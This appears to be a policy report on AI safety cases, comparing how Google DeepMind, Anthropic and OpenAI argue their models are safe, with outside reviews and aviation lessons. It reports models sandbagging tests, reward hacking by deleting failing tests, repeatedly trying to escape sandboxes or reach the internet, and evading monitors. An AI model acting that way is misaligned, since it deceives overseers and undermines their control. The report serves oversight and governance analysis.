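To argue that a model is "safe enough", a developer has to address every threshold on its list and also argue that it hasn't missed a serious danger. In their sketch of a safety case, Buhl and colleagues include a report on how the developer looked for risks and how outsiders verified its work. They add that some arguments may have little to do with a model's dangerous abilities. For example, a system might fail in a high-risk setting, or very wide use might have harmful effects spread across society. They mention such arguments only briefly because existing frameworks concentrate on capabilities.

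GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than its predecessor, but its deceptiveness fell outside OpenAI's tracked categories. If OpenAI had needed a safety case with a general top claim, its staff would have had to explain why the model was safe enough despite this, or admit that they couldn't.

A developer loses this benefit if it makes the top claim too narrow. Buhl and colleagues accept that early safety cases might cover only a few kinds of risk. A case for "no unacceptable biological or cyber risk" would have the same gaps as a framework with only those two categories.

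### From training to later review

A developer could use safety cases in all three ways throughout a model's life, but it would have different evidence at each stage.

| Stage | Was the framework followed? | Are the safeguards enough? | What else could go wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Plans for testing and security match the framework | An outline of the argument that the finished model will need | Ways the model could cause harm during training or testing |
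| Internal deployment | Staff have run the tests due by this stage | An argument that monitoring and limited access will prevent serious harm | Worrying behaviour that appeared during training |
| Release | All required tests and safeguards are complete | A full case, which reviewers must accept | Evidence of a thorough search for other dangers |
| Later review | Staff have monitored the model as promised | A comparison of new evidence with the case's assumptions | Incidents that suggest a missing threshold |

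Before training, a safety case is mostly a forecast. An early sketch can help the developer choose safeguards to build into the model, for example by filtering its training data, as Buhl and colleagues recommend. If a developer can't think of any argument that the finished model would be safe to use, it has a good reason to delay training.

A safety case for internal deployment depends heavily on what staff allow the model to do. A model that only answers questions might need only a simple case. If the company then lets it edit the code used to train its successor, the old case no longer covers the risk.

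Reviews can also examine earlier decisions. In its risk reports, Anthropic has to explain how it made decisions since the previous report to use certain powerful models internally, and whether those decisions still look reasonable given new information. This comes too late to change those decisions, but it could help the company make better ones.

### Google DeepMind's safety cases

Google DeepMind already includes safety cases in its framework. It defines one as "an assessable argument" that shows how the company has reduced the severe risks at a model's Critical Capability Levels to an acceptable level. Once a model reaches one of these levels, a safety case supplements the assessment of residual risk. A governance body must then find the residual risk acceptable before external release and, at the levels for AI research, before high-risk internal use as well.

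Google DeepMind requires a safety case only before it gives outsiders access to a model at the Critical level for weapons or hacking, not for further development of the model. Waiting until then would be too late to prevent an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

Google DeepMind may also skip its full assessment of dangerous capabilities for a small release to trusted testers, but only if its governance body judges that the risk would be acceptable even if the model had reached a threshold. In effect, the company assumes the model has dangerous capabilities and argues that the limited setting makes it safe enough. This is a sensible use of a control argument before testing is finished.

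The role of the safety case in Google DeepMind's framework has changed. Under version 2.0, a corporate body had to approve the safety case itself before general release (Google DeepMind, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that version 3.0 extended these reviews to large internal rollouts of models at some Critical levels. In the current version, the governance body decides whether the residual risk is acceptable and considers the safety case as part of that decision.

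A body that has to approve a safety case must find the argument convincing, whereas one that has to accept a risk might do so even if the argument is weak. The difference may be small in practice. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the current edition, calls the framework's new governance section thin and notes that the framework still relies on internal judgement.

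### Anthropic's affirmative case and risk reports

Anthropic borrowed from safety case methods in October 2024, when it began to require an "affirmative case" that a model was far enough below the company's thresholds. In safety case terms, this was an inability argument. Anthropic also introduced Capability Reports and Safeguard Reports, which collected the evidence for decision-makers.

Anthropic later used the same term for a different argument. On February 10, 2026, it wrote that it needed an affirmative case about misalignment once a model crossed a threshold for AI research. The company had to identify the most immediate and relevant risks from a model pursuing the wrong goals, and explain how it had reduced them. This was a good way to cover risks not listed in any threshold, because the company had to find the risks as well as reduce them. Version 3.0 replaced that policy two weeks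 later.

Anthropic's current policy includes more of the reasoning of a safety case but gives it less power to stop a model. In each risk report, Anthropic analyses the risk that remains from each threat after its safeguards. It must then keep its safeguards in line with the report or disclose important changes. But one report can cover many models, and Anthropic promises to delay a model until it has a strong safety argument only in limited circumstances, such as when it clearly leads its competitors. In other circumstances, it says only that it would strongly consider pausing.

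The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer usually approve the risk report. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must also approve it if marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, for instance because Anthropic argues that competitors' models are already just as dangerous. This power is narrower than the vetoes Mowshowitz described when version 3.0 came out.

Anthropic has to get an outside review if the report covers a model that has crossed the automated research threshold and the report's public version leaves out important information. The Trust can also request a review. The reviewers comment on the argument but don't approve it. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days of sending them the report, so the comments may arrive after the decision.

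### OpenAI's reports and the European Code

OpenAI's Safeguards Report already contains much of what a control argument needs, and one group writes it while another reviews it. Buhl and colleagues recommend that another part of the company stress-test a safety case, so OpenAI could add a team to look for flaws in the argument.

The report mainly lacks a precise top claim, because OpenAI hasn't defined when safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. OpenAI could define this in the rewrite it announced in August 2026.

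In its governance framework, OpenAI commits to something even closer to a safety case, documenting why a model's risks are acceptable and the foreseeable conditions under which that justification "may no longer hold". Suppose OpenAI justified releasing a model on the grounds that only approved security researchers could use its strongest hacking abilities. If the company then opened those abilities to everyone, it would need a new justification.

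The governance framework is also OpenAI's public summary of the safety framework it needs under the European Union's Code of Practice. The Code calls for developers to explain in writing why the risks are acceptable and when that justification would no longer hold. A developer that follows the Code may therefore have to write something very like a safety case.

Under the Code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), developers should also consider how they can reasonably foresee people using a model, including the software around it and the computing power available when it runs. An argument that covers a model with a minute to work on a problem may not hold if a customer gives it a day and better tools.

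### An invented example

Suppose a company has a model that can help people make biological weapons. This example and its numbers are invented. The company's risk tolerance is a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model's help causes a mass-casualty event.

The company expects 20 serious attempts a year. It estimates that the model's help would turn 0.2 percent of them into successful attacks. The model has two safeguards: training to refuse dangerous requests, which misses 5 percent of attempts, and a classifier, which misses 20 percent.

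| Plan | Calculation | Expected events per year | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| No safeguards | 20 × 0.002 | 0.04 | No-go |
| Both safeguards, with independent failures | 20 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.20 | 0.0004 | No-go |
| Both safeguards and vetted access, with independent failures | 2 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.20 | 0.00004 | Go |
| Both safeguards and vetted access, with linked failures | 2 × 0.002 × 0.05 × 0.60 | 0.00012 | No-go |

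Without safeguards, the company would expect one attack every 25 years. The two safeguards reduce the risk a hundredfold, but it is still four times the limit. The company therefore decides to give access only to researchers it has vetted, and expects this to cut serious attempts from 20 a year to two. The risk is now less than half the limit, so the release can go ahead.

Before the release, a reviewer asks whether the two safeguards fail independently. The company had tested them separately, so it now tries the jailbreaks that got past the refusal training on the classifier, and 60 percent get past that as well. A request disguised well enough to fool one safeguard may also fool the other. This puts the risk 20 percent above the limit, so the company has to hold the model back.

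### What a threshold alone would miss

The model is above the same capability threshold in every row of the table. Crossing the threshold shows that the company needs safeguards, but not whether the safeguards are good enough. If the framework had required only those two safeguards, the company could have released the model under the second plan, at four times its own risk tolerance.

With the safety case, the company can also see what it has to improve. Under the last plan, the classifier has to stop at least half of the attempts that get past the refusal training. If training on the new jailbreaks reduced the classifier's miss rate for those attempts from 60 to 40 percent, the risk would fall to 0.00008 and the release could go ahead. A later section examines whether anyone can estimate such numbers reliably.

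A reviewer could also object that vetting may remove mostly careless or unskilled attackers, so the two remaining attempts could be more dangerous than average. If the model helped 1 percent of them succeed instead of 0.2 percent, the third plan would have a risk of 0.0002, twice the limit, even if the safeguards failed independently. The company would have to show that its vetting also stops skilled attackers, which the capability threshold would not have prompted it to check.

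The company can also use the calculation to decide when to reopen the case. With the improved classifier, the risk stays within the limit only if serious attempts average no more than 2.5 a year. If the company's monitoring suggests there are three or more, the justification no longer holds. This threshold is much easier to act on than a promise to review the model periodically.

Competitors' models could also affect the decision, as they can at Google DeepMind. If a competitor already offered the same help with weaker safeguards, the company in the example could argue that its own model adds almost no risk, and it might change its decision from no-go to go.

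Whether that argument should count depends on the top claim. A limit on the total risk from people using the model would still rule out the release, whereas a limit on the risk the model adds to the world might allow it. The framework should specify which limit applies in advance, because a company that waits until the safety case is ready will be tempted to choose the one its model can meet.

The framework also has to deal with risks that add up across models. If the company had ten models, each with a risk of 1 in 10,000 per year, every safety case would pass, but the total risk would be about 1 in 1,000 per year. Each safety case covers only one system, so the framework would have to set a limit for the whole company and divide it among the models.

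Pistillo wants companies to update their frameworks when a safety case reveals a weakness in them. The company in the example should now require that its safeguards be tested together for every later model, instead of relying on another reviewer to ask the same question.

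## What safety cases have AI developers written so far?

No AI developer is known to have published a complete safety case that decided whether a leading model went ahead. Anthropic's published work comes closest. It has released detailed risk reports that outsiders have reviewed, but people were already using the models by then. OpenAI has done more to connect safety arguments to decisions. Under its September 2026 guidelines, senior leaders should approve a safety argument before a major training run continues. However, OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and no complete example from the company is publicly known.

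### Anthropic's sketches and its first risk report

In November 2024, Anthropic published three sketches of what a safety case might contain for a future model capable of sabotage. One used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, to look for signs of harmful plans. Another made a control argument based on monitoring and other safeguards. In the third, the developer would argue that training had given the model no incentive to commit sabotage. All three were about hypothetical models, so they didn't inform any decision.

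A year later, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) assessed the risk from real models, those the company had deployed as of summer 2025. The company wrote it as practice for obligations that its Responsible Scaling Policy might later impose. Two other Anthropic researchers reviewed the report, and so did METR, in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

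| Part of the argument | Anthropic's pilot report |
|---|---|
| Main claim | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 don't pose a significant risk of autonomous actions that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe |
| Scope | Internal and external use of both models, plus future models that meet certain conditions |
| Threats | Nine ways in which sabotage could prepare the ground for a catastrophe |
| Supporting arguments | The models don't seem to have consistent harmful aims, would find it hard to carry out serious sabotage unnoticed, and work under monitoring and other checks |
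| Evidence | Tests of the models' behaviour and abilities, and information about Anthropic's safeguards |
| Stated residual risk | "Very low, but not fully negligible" |
| METR's verdict | It agreed with the conclusion |

The threats are indirect. For example, a model that helps with safety research might do the work badly on purpose. Anthropic might then rely on a faulty method, and a later model could cause the catastrophe.

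The report is close to a safety case as Buhl and colleagues describe one, because it has a scope, an argument and evidence. Its objective is the weakest part, since Anthropic didn't quantify "very low".

The report also came out five months after Claude Opus 4 was released, too late to affect the release. Anthropic could still have restricted or withdrawn the model in response to the report, but it hadn't promised to do either if the argument failed.

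The part about future models could save a lot of work, since a developer wouldn't have to write a new safety case after every small improvement. But someone has to check that each new model meets the conditions. Otherwise, a developer could keep reusing an argument that its models have limited abilities after that is no longer true.

METR had more access for this review than for any of its previous evaluations. It saw drafts with and without the redactions, so it could check Anthropic's reasoning against evidence that the public never saw. This made the review much more useful than one based only on the published report.

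### METR's reviews of the 2026 reports

Anthropic's next sabotage report covered one model, Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had said a day earlier that it needed an affirmative case about misalignment for models past its AI research threshold, and the report presumably served as that case. The first version that METR reviewed was dated February 11, 2026, six days after the model's release.

METR again received an unredacted copy. Its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assessed whether the report contained enough information and whether the analysis was rigorous, and examined Anthropic's planned redactions. Anthropic then sent a revised version on March 3, and METR found its evidence generally clear but wanted more analysis in some places.

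METR (2026) published both reviews on March 12 and explained how they differed. It expected Anthropic to update the public report to match the March version, and promised another review if any further changes materially affected its opinions. This is a good precaution because reviewers often comment on a draft and never see what the company does with their comments.

METR's reviews came out five weeks after the model, too late to affect its release, but outsiders could use them to judge Anthropic's reasoning. Anthropic also had no formal assessment of Opus 4.6 from Apollo Research, which tests models for deception and sabotage. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that it declined to give one.

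METR raised a more serious objection to Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, which covers several threats. In the section on automated research, Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the report didn't adequately support this claim.

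METR criticised the support for the claim, which is different from saying the risk was high. But a safety case is supposed to give other people good reason to believe its claim, and by METR's standard this section didn't.

The claim also covered research "in any domain", so to support it Anthropic would have to address AI research, biology, weapons design and fields where nobody has yet imagined how automation might lead to disaster. A claim about a few named fields would have been easier to defend, although Anthropic would then have had to explain why the other fields didn't matter.

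METR (2026) published its original and updated reviews on May 8 and reported that Anthropic was expected to revise the public report. In the updated review, METR took the planned changes into account and still found the support inadequate. In Britain's offshore oil industry, a regulator with that opinion could have stopped the operator from going ahead by refusing to accept the safety case. Anthropic's policy only requires it to ask for comments in certain cases, so METR could publish its disagreement but not block the model.

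Even so, Anthropic gave a critic confidential material and let it publish an unfavourable verdict. Readers can now treat "very low" as a disputed judgement. Without the review, they would have had little reason beyond their own suspicions to question the section.

### Google DeepMind's argument about deceptive models

In May 2025, Google DeepMind researchers published an inability argument about "scheming", which means covertly pursuing aims the developer didn't intend. They claimed that to cause severe harm this way, a model must be able to get around oversight and understand its own situation well enough to plan.

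The researchers built tests for both abilities. They concluded that a model that fails these tests is almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm through scheming in real use. They also concluded that none of the leading models they tested showed worrying levels of either ability.

This is more like a traditional safety case than Anthropic's reports, because it has a narrow claim and a clear condition that would make it fail. It also doesn't depend on the model's intentions. But the argument covers only one kind of risk, and it isn't known to have determined whether any model was released.

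The conclusion was about models from early 2025. It may not hold for a model such as GPT-6 Astra, which could underperform on tests without being detected.

### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

OpenAI published guidelines for safety cases on September 28, 2026, during its 11-day pause that month and after the Hugging Face break-in. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these would be full safety cases, but OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star". It doubts that developers can yet make their arguments as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because each increase in AI capability can bring unexpected behaviour.

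The technical guidelines have three parts. Alignment training is meant to stop the model from learning bad behaviour. In reinforcement learning, a model can learn to exploit a flaw in how its work is scored, which researchers call reward hacking. For instance, a coding model might delete a failing test instead of fixing the program. If the scoring system rewards this, the model becomes more likely to do it again.

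The Indian Express article *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes several remedies. AI agents and people would check the training tasks for flaws, and the automated graders would penalise cheating. Developers would also track how often a model recognises that it is being tested, and set thresholds that block further progress.

OpenAI also wants to prevent graders from seeing the model's step-by-step reasoning. That reasoning could show that the model is cheating, but if graders punished suspicious reasoning, the model might learn to leave it out and cheat anyway. OpenAI therefore reserves the reasoning for its monitors, which are more useful if the model hasn't learned to tailor its reasoning to them.

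Containment is meant to keep a misbehaving model inside its sandbox. OpenAI recommends first analyzing the safety of the exercise, then using partly trained versions of the model to attack the sandbox and the computer systems around it. Testers should also attack any service that the model could reach, such as a stored copy of web pages. Using partly trained versions makes the test realistic, because the sandbox has to contain the model during training.

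Monitoring deals with whatever gets past the other safeguards. The monitoring system should catch nearly all misaligned actions, even if this means more false alarms, and alert someone on duty. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically. OpenAI also wants developers to keep unalterable records of what agents did, so that investigators can rely on them after an incident.

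### Who can object to a training run?

The guidelines also cover who writes, challenges and approves the safety case. Another member of the team should write a dissent, a report on how the run could go wrong. This gives reviewers a list of possible defeaters from someone who knows the project well, but the dissent's author may be reluctant to upset colleagues who want the run to start.

Several senior leaders then review the case, and each can veto the run. According to IT Home's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report, the reviewers include the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. The leaders responsible for the run would also be accountable for the safety case and any incident, including in their performance reviews.

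This is a much stronger check than OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, which can only advise. An unconvinced head of safety doesn't have to win over a majority. Still, all the named reviewers work for OpenAI, so they face some of the same commercial pressure, and it is unconfirmed whether the chief executive could overrule them.

Auditors should have access to the safety case and the evidence for it. The team should pause the run if a new finding undermines the case, such as a test showing that a monitor misses far more escape attempts than the reviewers assumed.

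Developers should also be able to trace how they have used a misaligned model, for example to produce training data or grade other models. Otherwise, a company could stop the bad training run and still pass its effects on to the next model. After serious incidents, OpenAI would investigate the cause and publicly disclose what happened.

How much the public learns will depend on how "serious" is defined. California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general alleges that the Hugging Face break-in was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If OpenAI counted only a few of those incidents as serious, it could keep most of them private under the guidelines.

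In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz called the guidelines a good list to aim for and thought following them fully would be a great improvement. But he doubted they would amount to a real safety case for a sufficiently advanced AI, and he worried about relying on a list of risks that might be incomplete. He also wanted OpenAI to count an attempt at misaligned behaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it or the model gave up.

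He is right about failed attempts. If a model tries to escape 50 times and the sandbox holds each time, the containment is working but the alignment training isn't. A company that counted only successful escapes would miss the training problem until a model escaped.

The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, so they don't cover internal or external deployment. They may not fully cover testing either, because a safety case for a training run wouldn't necessarily cover an evaluation like the one that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The guidelines fit the September incident much better because it happened during training.

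### What OpenAI had in use by November

OpenAI said in September that it had started applying the guidelines and was working on a framework to codify them. By November 18, it reported that it had introduced safety cases and now required stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It acknowledged that these requirements were slowing its releases.

Before each stage of a model's life, safety reviewers consider whether the protections together are enough for what the model can do and what it can access. During training, OpenAI relies more on sandboxes and monitoring because it can't yet be sure that the model is aligned. Alignment matters more later, when the model has wider access.

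The company also trains its frontier models without live internet access. In exercises, its strongest models repeatedly try to reach the internet, escape the sandbox or contact agents they should be isolated from. This gives OpenAI some of the evidence it would need for a control argument. But a safety review could use that evidence without being a full safety case, and OpenAI hasn't made clear whether every review has to include one.

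According to an unconfirmed report, OpenAI has also required an approved safety justification before anyone runs an agent workload (a job in which AI agents carry out tasks). If this rule exists, it would help close the gap around testing, because the Hugging Face evaluation was an agent workload.

### The embedded assessors

On November 16, OpenAI announced that four outside organisations had agreed to assess its models and safeguards from inside the company. OpenAI said the assessments would complement its safety cases and support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six technology companies signed in September.

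| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect this | Four months; OpenAI chooses which staff it can speak to |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | One run; a broader assessment of the monitors isn't final |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
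| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will publish some findings |

Apollo's assessment is the most like a safety case. Its team of six will examine four claims:

- Training didn't give models an incentive to subvert their developer's intentions.
- Strong tests and deliberate attempts to provoke subversion don't produce it.
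- Models haven't attempted subversion during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind subversion.

OpenAI's claim about internal use depends on its claim about detection, because seeing no attempts at subversion is reassuring only if the company would have noticed one. The claim about tests has a similar weakness, because a model that recognises a test may behave better than usual. The claim about training is useful partly because it doesn't depend on detecting subversion. It also resembles the argument about incentives that Anthropic sketched in 2024.

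Even if all four claims are true, they wouldn't make a complete safety case, because they don't cover people misusing a model or a model causing damage by mistake. But Apollo will be testing specific claims that could turn out to be false, which is more informative than giving a general opinion on whether OpenAI takes safety seriously.

Transluce could give outsiders their closest view of OpenAI's own arguments, because it will see some of the company's safety case documents. It also hopes to return for about eight weeks in early 2027 to learn how test results affect release decisions. This is probably the most important thing for an outsider to find out, since a company can run excellent tests and then ignore the results.

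### What the assessors can publish

Apollo plans two public reports, one on training incentives and the other on its remaining claims. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence for its conclusions, but cannot ask for a removal simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the missing material affects its conclusions, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

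The rules are stricter for what employees say. Apollo can publish information from those conversations only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that a monitor was switched off for two weeks. If the records don't show this and OpenAI won't confirm it, Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how this limits its conclusions, but it can't reveal what the engineer said.

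Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also withhold information for reasons of technical difficulty, security or intellectual property. Some secrecy is reasonable, since details of how the monitors work could help someone evade them. But OpenAI itself decides when those reasons apply, and an assessor may not be able to tell whether it is using them fairly.

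METR has shown that looser terms are possible. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* was a pilot study of the risks from AI companies' internal use of their models. The participating companies had no right to approve the industry-wide report. METR saw this as an improvement on earlier arrangements but warned that the pilot wasn't designed to provide robust accountability.

### Is this employee-level access?

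In September, Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". Many safety researchers think the November agreements fall far short of that. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She also said that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees in any real sense.

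If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. This could discourage the people with the most worrying information. OpenAI had also recently fired three safety researchers who were closely involved with METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately during an outside collaboration. All three criticised the new terms. Mowshowitz thinks the firings, justified or not, could make other employees more cautious.

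OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors can ask to speak to other employees and can request official statements about things they learn informally. The company is right that the practice is new. But people can easily compare the access Altman promised with the access the assessors got, and the lack of an industry standard doesn't explain the difference.

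In October, METR had said that outside evaluators should ideally have about the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than METR had proposed, but METR can set its own priorities and design its own experiments within the chosen training run.

More access would also require more time and people. The outside team that investigated the Hugging Face break-in had six days on site and had to rely on AI agents for much of its analysis, though it considered their judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. Apollo's six people will have four months, so they should be able to check much more of the evidence themselves.

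According to Mowshowitz, none of the four assessments covers whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. An assessor might find that a monitor works well without asking whether staff always switch it on, or whether a leader has ever vetoed a run. The agreements also aren't known to let any assessor halt a training run or a release.

### Which documents could have stopped a model?

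| Document or assessment | Decision it informed | Who reviewed it | Could it have stopped the model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's sketches, 2024 | None, since the models were imaginary | No formal review confirmed | No |
| Google DeepMind's argument about scheming, 2025 | None confirmed | No review by a decision-making body confirmed | Not by itself |
| Anthropic's pilot sabotage report, October 2025 | None; written as practice | Anthropic staff and METR | No, the models were already in use |
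| Anthropic's sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, February and March 2026 | Presumably whether Anthropic had met its own requirement on misalignment | METR | Not the original release, which came first |
| Anthropic's risk report, February 2026 | Whether the company considered its models' risks acceptable | METR, for the section on automated research | Only if Anthropic chose to act; METR had no veto |
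| OpenAI's safety cases for training, from September 2026 | Whether a reinforcement learning run should continue | Senior leaders; Transluce will see some documents | Yes, under the guidelines, but no veto is publicly known |
| Embedded assessments at OpenAI, from November 2026 | None yet | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are the reviewers | No such power confirmed |

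## Can a safety case carry a go/no-go decision?

A safety case can justify a no-go decision more easily than a go decision. A developer that can't write a convincing argument that its model is safe enough has a good reason to wait. But even a convincing argument may depend on weak evidence or leave out a danger that nobody thought of, and its writers probably wanted the model to pass.

### Weak evidence

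Tests of AI models can be misleading, because some models can recognise a test or, like GPT-6 Astra, hide what they can do. Developers can look for signs of this in a model's step-by-step reasoning, but Astra's reasoning is reportedly harder to monitor than that of earlier models, so OpenAI is less able to check test results that it has more reason to doubt.

Evidence can also be weak without any deception by a model. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of whether AI helps novices with laboratory work. From June to August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave 77 of them the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen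 for dangerous requests. The other 76 had only the internet.

The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a laboratory virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with five without it (6.6 percent). With only nine successes, the 95 percent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates ran from 0.24 to 2.62. AI might have cut the success rate by three quarters or raised it to more than two and a half times the rate without AI, so a developer couldn't cite this result as proof that its models don't help novices.

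The researchers sized the trial for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it, so it was too small for the rates they got. They calculated that a trial like this would miss a real doubling of the odds of success about two times in three.

Other results from the trial suggest that AI helped a little. 69 percent of people with AI succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55 percent of those without it. When the researchers combined all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. A developer could therefore cite the same trial as evidence of "no help" or "some help", depending on which measure it chose.

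Hong and colleagues also warn against treating their results as a worst case. The participants had only four hours of training in using AI, and 40 percent of those with access to AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. However, a real attacker would also have to obtain materials and set up a laboratory, which the participants didn't have to do. Developers had released newer models by the time the results came out, six months after the trial ended.

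Uncertainty this large could easily reverse a decision. In the earlier invented example, the company's limit was two and a half times the risk of the plan that passed, but the two ends of the trial's main range differ by a factor of eleven.

A developer can reply that safety cases are designed for uncertainty, because reviewers start by assuming that the model is unsafe. The developer could show that the model would be safe enough even at the pessimistic end of the range. It could also concede that the model helps novices and argue that its safeguards would stop them.

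This is a good reply to the problem with the biology trial, since a larger trial would narrow the range. It is much less convincing for a model that recognises tests, because more tests would only measure more precisely how the model behaves in tests it recognises. The developer needs other kinds of evidence, such as records of real use or studies of the model's internal workings. But weak tests are no reason to return to fixed capability thresholds, because developers use the same tests to decide whether a model has crossed one.

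### When the writers want a yes

On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after fuel leaked onto a hot pipe. All 14 people on board died. The manufacturer, BAE Systems, and a team from Britain's Ministry of Defence had finished a safety case for the aircraft 18 months earlier.

*The Nimrod Review*, Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 inquiry report, called the Nimrod aircraft's safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". According to extracts in the London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, most of the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. They spent nearly four years and more than £400,000 on the safety case but missed the main dangers.

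Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, told nuclear engineers that the safety case's writers had failed to deal properly with 40 percent of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. They hadn't addressed the lack of a fire suppression system in a bay where fuel could reach very hot pipes. The people at the Nimrod's home base had the most experience of flying and maintaining the aircraft, but few of them knew that the safety case existed.

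An AI developer could easily make the same mistake. Its earlier models haven't caused a catastrophe, so its staff might treat the safety case for the next one as paperwork. They would have even less excuse than the Nimrod's engineers, because the Nimrod had flown for decades, while a new AI model may have abilities that none of its predecessors had.

Haddon-Cave also warned about safety engineers' diagrams, which start with the goal of showing that the system is safe, so the writer may work backwards from that conclusion. He recommended an article by the safety engineer Tim Kelly, who describes an "apologetic safety case", in which the writers explain away a flaw because a redesign would be too expensive. For example, an AI developer might write that its monitor misses some escape attempts but that this is acceptable because the sandbox should hold.

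Developers can respond by assigning someone to argue against going ahead. OpenAI's training guidelines call for a dissent report and let several senior leaders veto a run. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) recommends that people outside the company also search for defeaters, with the explicit goal of finding flaws in the argument, because developers tend to have blind spots about their own systems.

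The Nimrod safety case failed even though it had an independent adviser, the defence technology company QinetiQ. It got its final approval during a PowerPoint presentation. Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases tended to check the process instead of the substance.

Outside review is a good answer to motivated reasoning only if the reviewers test the argument itself, have enough time to do it, and have some power over the decision. METR publicly rejected Anthropic's argument about automated research, which shows that outside review of AI companies can be more than a formality, but METR couldn't stop the company from using the model.

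Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when people use them properly. He wanted the armed services to write their own, with a major role for the people who operate and maintain the equipment. He also wanted to rename them "risk cases", so that writers would concentrate on managing risk instead of assuming safety. The Ministry of Defence rejected risk cases, according to Feakins and colleagues, but it kept safety cases. A UK government manual for military aircraft now has a chapter on their common pitfalls.

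AI developers could follow the same advice by having the engineers who run the training clusters and the staff who investigate misuse help write the safety case. They are the most likely to know, for example, that a monitor often stops working or that users have found a way around a filter.

### Dangers that nobody listed

A developer can only argue about dangers that someone has thought of. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, the developer promises to monitor for new kinds of attack. Barrett and colleagues point out that if a reviewer doubts the monitoring would work in time, the developer should estimate the risk from that doubt. That would mean estimating the likelihood and severity of an attack nobody has imagined.

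One suggestion is to rely more on resilience, which means limiting damage and recovering from it whatever the cause. A developer might not know how its model could cause harm, but it can still check that staff can shut the model down quickly and that a failure in one system wouldn't spread to others.

Collman and colleagues think incomplete lists of risks are especially dangerous for some systems. If an attacker or a model is very good at finding weak points, protecting 99 percent of them may achieve almost nothing, because the attacker or model will use the rest. They contrast AI companies with the oil industry, which often separates known risks from unknown ones. Managers formally accept each known risk or plan how to reduce it, and investigators use accidents and near misses to find unrecorded ones.

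A developer can copy this practice in a safety case with a general top claim, which has to cover the search for unlisted dangers anyway. Most frameworks don't describe such a search, according to SaferAI. But even a thorough search can't prove that a list of dangers is complete, so for the worst harms the developer also needs safeguards that work against many kinds of danger, such as strict limits on a model's internet access.

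### No agreed standard of "safe enough"

The standards ISO 26262 for cars and DO-178C for aircraft software define how rigorous safety work must be for a given level of risk. Barrett and colleagues note that frontier AI has no equivalent, so each developer decides for itself how much work is enough. SaferAI found that no company had properly defined its risk tolerance. Two companies could therefore write equally good safety cases for similar models and make opposite decisions, if one accepts a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 and the other only 1 in a million.

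Feakins and colleagues propose using the principle behind Britain's offshore rules, that risks should be "as low as reasonably practicable". A company could then leave out a safeguard only if its cost would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. They think this would help with extreme risks, because in an ordinary calculation that counts human extinction as infinitely bad, even a tiny chance of it would rule out every model.

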